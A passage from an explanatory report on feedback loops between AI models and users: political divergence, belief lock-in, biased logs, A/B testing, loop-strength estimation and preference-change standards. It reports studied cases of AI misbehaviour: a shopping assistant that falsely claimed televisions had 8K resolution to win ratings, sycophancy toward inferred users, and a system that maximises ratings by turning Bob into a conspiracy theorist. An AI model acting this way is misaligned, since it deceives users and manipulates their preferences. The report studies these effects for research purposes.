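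Pooling changes the models' inputs. With complete pooling, the remaining 3.8 per cent probably comes mostly from random differences between the samples and training runs. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the decline is steady.

### When choice and training reinforce each other

Törnberg and colleagues describe a "centrifugal alignment spiral" in which small differences between models attract different users, whose feedback makes the differences larger. They simulated it with 5,000 users and four models, each with a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right).

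A version with two models shows when the spiral starts. Suppose half of all users sit at −0.4 and half at 0.4, while the models sit at −d and d. Users are more likely to choose the closer model, and c measures how much they care about political fit. Under the simulation's choice rule, the average user of the right-leaning model then sits at 0.4 × tanh(cd), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. In each round the model moves a fraction η of the way towards its average user, while regularisation pulls it back towards the centre by a fraction r:

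d′ = d + η(0.4 tanh(cd) − d) − rd.

When d is small, tanh(cd) is close to cd, so the gap grows if

0.4c > 1 + r/η.

With the simulation's standard values, η = 0.05 and r = 0.01, a small gap between the models grows only if c exceeds 3. At c = 4, it grows by 2 per cent a round until the models settle at about −0.26 and 0.26. At c = 2, it shrinks by 2 per cent a round. Heseltine and colleagues' experiment is compatible with values of c from about 1 to 4, depending on how different the participants thought the models were. Only values above 3 produce a spiral here. Törnberg and colleagues' full simulation also gives both outcomes.

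Shuffling the feedback between models kept them close together, even though users still chose models based on politics. The spiral in the simulation therefore occurs only if each model learns from its own audience.

The evidence for the spiral is uneven. Experiments on people support the claim that politics affects which model they choose. The evidence that training on feedback from different audiences makes models diverge comes only from synthetic feedback, and the evidence on what happens when choice and training interact repeatedly comes only from simulations. Nobody has tested whether real users would notice the differences that such training creates and choose accordingly.

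### Personalisation instead of separate models

One model could also serve both groups by adapting to each user. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on a balanced mix of feedback that stated whether each user was a Democrat or a Republican. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24 per cent of new questions, but Qwen did so for only 3–4 per cent. In the earlier experiment, Qwen's copies had diverged most and Mistral's least. This pattern hints that personalisation can substitute for separate models, but the researchers trained each personalised model only once, so it may be a coincidence.

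Existing models adapt to their users to some extent. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, show that standard tests of political bias partly measure how models accommodate the person who seems to be asking. But a model can adapt and still keep its general leaning. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked Grok about Catalan independence and scored its answers on a scale where a refusal counts as 5 and lower numbers favour union with Spain. Grok often refused, but when it answered, its average was 1.38 for users who said they were strongly unionist and 3.14 for those who said they were moderately pro-independence. Both averages favour union, though less strongly for the pro-independence users.

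Lock-in is also possible with personalised models. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. With a single user, N is 2 and the threshold is λ₁λ₂ = 1, so trust of 0.11 each way is far too low to reach it. But if a sycophantic model returns the user's belief with twice the confidence (λ₁ = 2), the user crosses the threshold by giving the model's answers more than half the weight they give their own beliefs.

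### Why one predicts convergence and the other division

In the lock-in equations, users can change their beliefs but all share one model, and they come to agree whether or not they are right. In the equations for the spiral, users' politics are fixed but they can switch between several models, and each model shifts towards the users it attracts.

Real people can both choose a model they like and learn from it. If they do, each audience could become more uniform while the audiences move further apart. The outcome may also depend on the subject, since the lock-in equations concern a question with a correct answer and the spiral concerns political preferences. A population could share a mistaken belief about something neither political party cares about, such as how late clients pay, while the models it uses diverge on immigration.

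### What pooling might strengthen

Pooling feedback reduced division in Törnberg and colleagues' experiment, but it forces developers to decide whose preferences count. According to *The Politics of AI*, 30.1 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026, a gap that education largely explains. A developer who pooled all clicks would therefore give slightly more weight to Democrats. RLHF with a weak KL penalty could then turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform answers in every model that used the pool.

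Pooling may also strengthen a shared loop, though this is an inference from the two papers' equations that neither paper tests. Say the 100 business owners are split equally between two models, with trust of 0.11 each way. If each model learns only from its own 50 users, the product is 50 × 0.11² = 0.605, and both groups converge on the truth. If both models learn from all 100 owners, the product returns to 1.21, and everyone locks in to the same error. That error would probably be smaller, because the larger pool averages more people's observations, but no separate group would remain to expose it.

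A different model of learning gives this inference some indirect support. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and with the output of an AI trained on everyone's beliefs. Suppose two-thirds of people belong to a majority group, and contact is five times as likely within a group as between groups. Without AI, the majority has 76 per cent of the influence on the final belief, though it makes up only 67 per cent of the population. If an AI trains on the groups in proportion to their size, and everyone gives its output a weight of 0.3, the majority's influence falls. It falls to 71 per cent if each update of the AI gives current beliefs a weight of 0.9, and to 68 per cent if that weight is 0.1. Slower updating brings the majority's influence closer to its share of the population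 because it preserves more of what people believed before they influenced one another.

A pooled model can therefore improve what people learn. But Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the model updates too fast, almost no choice of training weights reliably improves learning across different levels of segregation and reliance on AI. They also prove that replacing two specialised models with one general model makes learning worse on at least one topic. In that proof, each specialised model learns from the people with first-hand knowledge of its topic. Knowledge isn't divided so cleanly between political audiences, so the result doesn't show that partisan models would help people learn.

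Whether pooling strengthens the loop also depends on how models combine reports. If a model becomes more confident with every report that agrees, pooling strengthens the loop. If it only averages the reports, the product stays at λ₂ whether 50 people contribute or 100, so pooling can reduce division without bringing lock-in closer.

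## Finding a feedback loop and choosing where to intervene

To find a feedback loop, a developer has to measure how much the model's outputs change what people choose and how much those choices change the next version. Suppose a model starts writing 10 percentage points more of its reminders in a brief style, and the share of brief reminders among those that users keep rises by 6 points. Suppose also that for every 10-point rise in that share, the next version writes 5 points more of its reminders briefly. The original 10-point shift then becomes 3 points in the next version and 0.9 in the one after, because each pass through the loop multiplies it by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If either effect were zero, there would be no loop. If the product of the two were above 1, the shift would keep growing.

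### Why logs are not enough

A developer can measure the second link by training a model with and without recent user data. The first link is harder to measure because of exposure bias. As *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) explains, an item's click rate in a recommender's log depends on both its appeal and whether, where and to whom the system showed it.

The remedy is to randomise some of what people see. The website Upworthy showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article and picture, so a difference in clicks reflects the wording alone. Randomising a small part of a feed helps less. KuaiRand, a dataset of short videos, includes clips that the platform inserted at random, but its viewers' histories still come mostly from ordinary recommendations.

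Researchers can also test whether a method for inferring users' preferences is biased by how often users were shown each item. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) varied how often a small set of items appeared in the training data. The inferred preferences should have stayed the same, so any large change was a sign of exposure bias.

Comparisons between language models have a similar problem when users pick their own model. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates it highly. Suppose 80 per cent of users like concise answers, the rest like detailed ones, and everyone picks the model that suits them. If users are satisfied with 90 per cent of answers in their preferred style and 40 per cent of the others, both models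 have a satisfaction rate of 90 per cent in the log. If the developer assigned the models at random, the concise one would satisfy users 80 per cent of the time and the detailed one 50 per cent.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a small randomised experiment can correct this bias if the developer can also rerun each model on stored prompts. The experiment shows how people rate a given answer when they didn't choose the model, and the reruns show what each model would have answered. Together they give each model's average rating, and the large log only makes the estimate more precise. However, the proof covers only single answers from models that know nothing about the user beyond the prompt. The method can therefore compare two models fairly, but it can't measure a feedback loop, which involves repeated interaction.

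### Older models and staggered releases

To find out how a model changes people over months, a developer can keep a random group of users on an older version. But if both versions keep training on data from all users, each group's behaviour affects the version the other group uses, which distorts the comparison. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a new algorithm whose users watch more recent content. Their viewing also trains the old algorithm, which then learns more about recent content. If the new algorithm alone would raise watch time by 10 per cent, and the shared data raises the old one's by 4 per cent, the test shows a gain of only about 6 per cent.

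*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, 2023) reports evidence of this bias in a large test on a global recommender. Training each algorithm only on its own group's data reduces the bias but gives each algorithm less data to learn from. In Brennan's simulations, this design and two others reduced the bias without removing it. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the shared data and reweighting it, so that each algorithm trains on the mix of data it would have had if it had run alone. This works only if the weights are accurate.

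Freezing the older version prevents contamination on the model's side, because its weights no longer change. But a frozen model also goes out of date, so after a year the two groups' models differ in how current they are as well as in how much they have learned from users. A third group, with a model retrained only on new data from outside the loop, would help separate the two effects.

A staggered release needs no permanent control group. Suppose a random half of users gets a new version in January and the other half gets it in February. Among reminders that people write unaided, the share that are brief rises during January from 40 to 52 per cent in the first group and from 40 to 43 per cent in the second. The new version therefore accounts for about 9 points of the first group's 12-point rise. The comparison ends in February, so it misses slower changes. It also understates the effect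 if people in the second group copy reminders they receive from the first.

### Estimating feedback from three successive models

Hardt shows how to estimate the strength of a loop from the models themselves. Without regularisation, each new model equals a stable component plus β times the current model. The stable component cancels when we subtract one model from the next, so each change is β times the previous change. If three successive predictions are 0, 0.3 and 0.51, the changes are 0.3 and 0.21, and

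β = 0.21/0.3 = 0.7.

The stable component is 0.3 − 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so retraining will eventually settle at a prediction of 0.3/(1 − 0.7) = 1, which the developer can adopt immediately. With a penalty of δ, the developer multiplies the ratio by 1 + δ. For example, predictions of 0, 0.15 and 0.24 with δ = 1 give β = 2 × 0.09/0.15 = 1.2. If feedback is stronger for some items than others, the developer has to calculate the ratio separately for each item.

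The estimate fails when the environment drifts between retrainings, because the stable component no longer cancels. Suppose that component rises from 0.3 to 0.36 before the second retraining. The third prediction is then 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.57, and the estimate of β rises to 0.27/0.3 = 0.9. That estimate implies that retraining will settle at 3, but the true value is 1.2. With no feedback, the same drift would produce an estimate of 0.2. A change in how strongly people react also distorts the estimate.

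Hardt's result assumes unlimited data, and with real samples the method works best early on. After ten retrainings in the original example, the next two changes are only about 0.008 and 0.006. An error of 0.003 in the last prediction would then raise the estimate from 0.7 to about 1.05, wrongly suggesting a runaway feedback loop.

Randomisation can keep drift out of the estimate. Suppose the developer uses a prediction of 0.3 for a random half of users and 0.5 for the other half in the same week. The equation then gives average outcomes of 0.57 and 0.71. Drift affects both halves equally, so it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. The difference in outcomes divided by the difference in predictions is 0.14/0.2 = 0.7.

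### What each intervention costs

Estimating the loop's strength also helps predict how much an intervention could achieve. If each pass through the loop multiplies a shift by g, a bias that training adds in every round builds up to 1/(1 − g) times the amount added per round. Halving the strength of either link halves g. If g is 0.9, this reduces the buildup from 10 times to 1.8 times. If g is 0.3, it only reduces the buildup from 1.4 times to 1.2 times, which may not be worth the effort.

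| Intervention | Kind | Acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show some options at random | Alters inputs | Model and users | Some people get worse answers |
| Add data from outside the loop | Alters inputs | Model | Somebody has to collect it and keep it current |
| Retrain in smaller steps | Attenuates updating | Model | Real errors last longer |
| Hold back updates until they pass tests | Attenuates updating | Model | Good updates wait too |
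| Warn users about flattery or bias | Attenuates updating | Users | They may discount good advice |
| Switch off memory | Removes an option | Users | They have to repeat themselves |
| Withhold a feature | Removes an option | Users | They lose its benefits, and the developer loses evidence about it |

Exploration, one way to change inputs, has been effective in a live system, though not always to users' benefit. The sleep reminders on a Chinese video platform probably helped its recommender find videos that kept people awake. Pooling feedback from different audiences, another way to change inputs, kept models from diverging in Törnberg and colleagues' experiments.

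Data from outside the loop corrects the model more slowly if the developer also keeps all the old generated data. Hardt shows that the model's deviation from human writing then shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−h), where t is the number of rounds and h is the human share of each new batch. To halve the deviation, the total number of rounds must grow about 1,000-fold if h is a tenth, but only fourfold if h is a half.

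Slower updating delays the correction of errors. Suppose a model says that clients legally have 60 days to pay when they have 30, and users' corrections all give the right figure. If each retraining removes half of the remaining error, 90 per cent of it is gone within four rounds. If each removes a tenth, that takes 22 rounds, or nearly two years of monthly retraining. Another option is a gate, which blocks an update until it passes certain tests. How well a gate works depends on what those tests measure, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

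Another option is for users to change their beliefs less in response to what the AI says. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, delusional spirals were rarer when users were aware of flattery. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about bias also made ChatGPT less effective at correcting misconceptions.

Switching off memory prevents a saved claim from influencing later chats but also removes useful notes. Withholding a feature from everyone stops the developer from learning whether it was harmful, so it makes sense to withhold it from a random group first. A smaller change, such as adding a cost to each delegated task, can protect users' skills without removing the feature.

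### Rating answers after their consequences

A developer can also change what raters are asked to judge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate a conversation as soon as it ends are partly rating what they expect to happen next, and a chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Their method therefore shows raters a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. The simulation does not rely on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting them.

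They tested this by training small language models as shopping assistants. The assistant could see the products' features, but customers had to ask about them. A customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When simulated customers rated the chats immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while their utility fell below zero. In one example, the assistant said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

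Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally straight after the chat, so a test based on those ratings would have missed the difference.

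This method suits shopping well because a product either has a feature, such as 8K resolution, or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more adaptive simulations. Even if the assistant can't manipulate the simulation, an inaccurate one can train it towards the wrong outcome. Waiting for real outcomes avoids this problem but takes time. With Cursor's five-hour cycle, a rating that arrives after 30 days applies to a model 144 versions old.

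### Training from written principles

Training from written principles reduces the need for user ratings. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises answers using a list of principles. It then uses the same principles to choose the better answer in each pair, and the developer trains a reward model on those choices. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning from AI feedback performs about as well as RLHF.

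Users' clicks do not directly change the principles, so they can act as a stable signal. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2 with user feedback alone, which is enough for it to run away. If fixed principles supply half of the training signal, the strength falls to 0.6 and retraining settles. Some feedback remains, because developers may revise their principles when users complain, and the judging model learned from human writing. However, users have less power to correct a bad principle, or the judging model's misinterpretation of a good one.

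An AI judge may also miss the same things as a human rater. The simulated customers who rewarded false claims about televisions were language models, but they were predicting a customer's satisfaction rather than applying a principle against false claims. A judge that had such a principle and could see the product details might have caught the errors.

### Making feedback easier to interpret

Many developers will keep using ratings, and the design of the feedback form affects what those ratings mean. Frik, Bernd and colleagues studied this with the online marketplace eBay (*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, 2026). They inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. They also asked 24 eBay experts to evaluate some existing designs, and tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, who imagined problems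 such as a biased or inaccurate answer.

The users readily chose thumbs-down for an unhelpful answer, but some looked for another option when the problem seemed serious, because they thought the thumbs were only for voting. They also disagreed about whether a thumb rated the latest output or the whole feature. Training on such clicks may penalise a good answer because the user disliked the feature. Most of the existing products did not explain what would happen to the feedback, and they prompted users for praise less often than for complaints.

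Frik and colleagues recommend placing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below the output, with a label that specifies what users are rating. They also recommend optional preset reasons, a text box and a separate way to report serious problems. They advise caution with labels such as "Helpful", which could make people overlook issues like bias.

The study tested whether people could use the form. It didn't test whether their answers would train a better model, though Frik and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which models learned best from several kinds of feedback combined. But detailed forms take effort, so the people who complete them may be unrepresentative. Treiman and colleagues' experiments suggest that explaining how the company will use people's answers could also change those answers.

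### Whose preferences should count?

Even with clearer forms and later ratings, it is still unclear how to judge a system that changes what people want. The invoice assistant that changed an owner's taste from formal to brief reminders scored 8.4 out of ten by the owner's tastes at the time, while one that kept writing formal reminders scored 6. But if the owner would originally have approved of only 30 per cent of the brief reminders, the first assistant scores 3 by the owner's original taste.

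*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to people whose preferences change. In its main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time will convert him. The same numbers could describe somebody who hates exercise until a coach persuades them to try it, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the change was good.

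They compare eight standards and find a weakness in each.

| Standard | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final | Those held at the end | Ignores earlier objections to the change |
| Initial | Those held at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | Those people would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
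| Constrained real-time | Those held at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter them | May permit very little |
| Myopic | Those held now, ignoring the future | Can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to hold | May permit only inaction |

Serving a user's initial preferences has risks, even though it may seem the safest choice. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob will ask for conspiracy theories again. Serving initial preferences can also change a person for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into that life and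 keeps him there.

Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles the final standard, since raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Ratings that people give after seeing an answer's consequences have the same weakness. This weakness did no harm in the shopping experiment, because the customers' requirements stayed fixed.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, unambiguous desirability, accepts a system only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to hold. Among the systems that pass, it picks one that can't be made better under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. This protects Bob from conversion, but only inaction passes in his case, and Carroll and colleagues concede that this may happen in many settings. One extreme set of preferences is enough to rule out help that would be better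 than inaction under all the others. For example, a programme to help somebody stop gambling would fail if they could become so addicted that they no longer wanted to stop.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so a standard that usually recommends inaction is of little practical use. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being under five constraints:

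- It should not set people's immediate wants against their longer-term goals and values.
- People should endorse the result afterwards.
- Its influence on their preferences should stay within limits.
- It should not increase the factual errors on which their preferences depend.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the preferences the person ends up with, so a converted Bob would pass that test. The constraint on factual errors might still exclude false conspiracy theories, but it wouldn't prevent a change of taste from formal reminders to brief ones. Whether such a change is allowed depends largely on the limit on influence, which compares people's preferences with those they would have had under some baseline, such as a human tutor in education. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the measure of distance or the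 size of the limit, so a developer could choose them to allow almost any change or almost none.

Their formula also penalises lasting changes heavily, because it adds up the distance from the baseline at every step. If a chatbot gets somebody interested in the piano and their preferences stay one unit from the baseline, the total reaches a limit of 10 in ten steps. A manipulation that shifts their preferences by three units for two steps and then wears off adds only 6, though a separate cap on the distance at any one step might catch it.

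A developer can report results by several standards, as Carroll and other colleagues did in their 2022 recommender simulation, and be most suspicious of a system that does well only by the preferences it produced. The developer can also ask people, before they use the system, which changes they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 model can't express this kind of preference directly. An owner might want an assistant to teach them to write shorter reminders, but not to make them more suspicious of their clients. The assistant can't have influenced an answer given before the owner used it, although the owner may not yet know what the change would be like.
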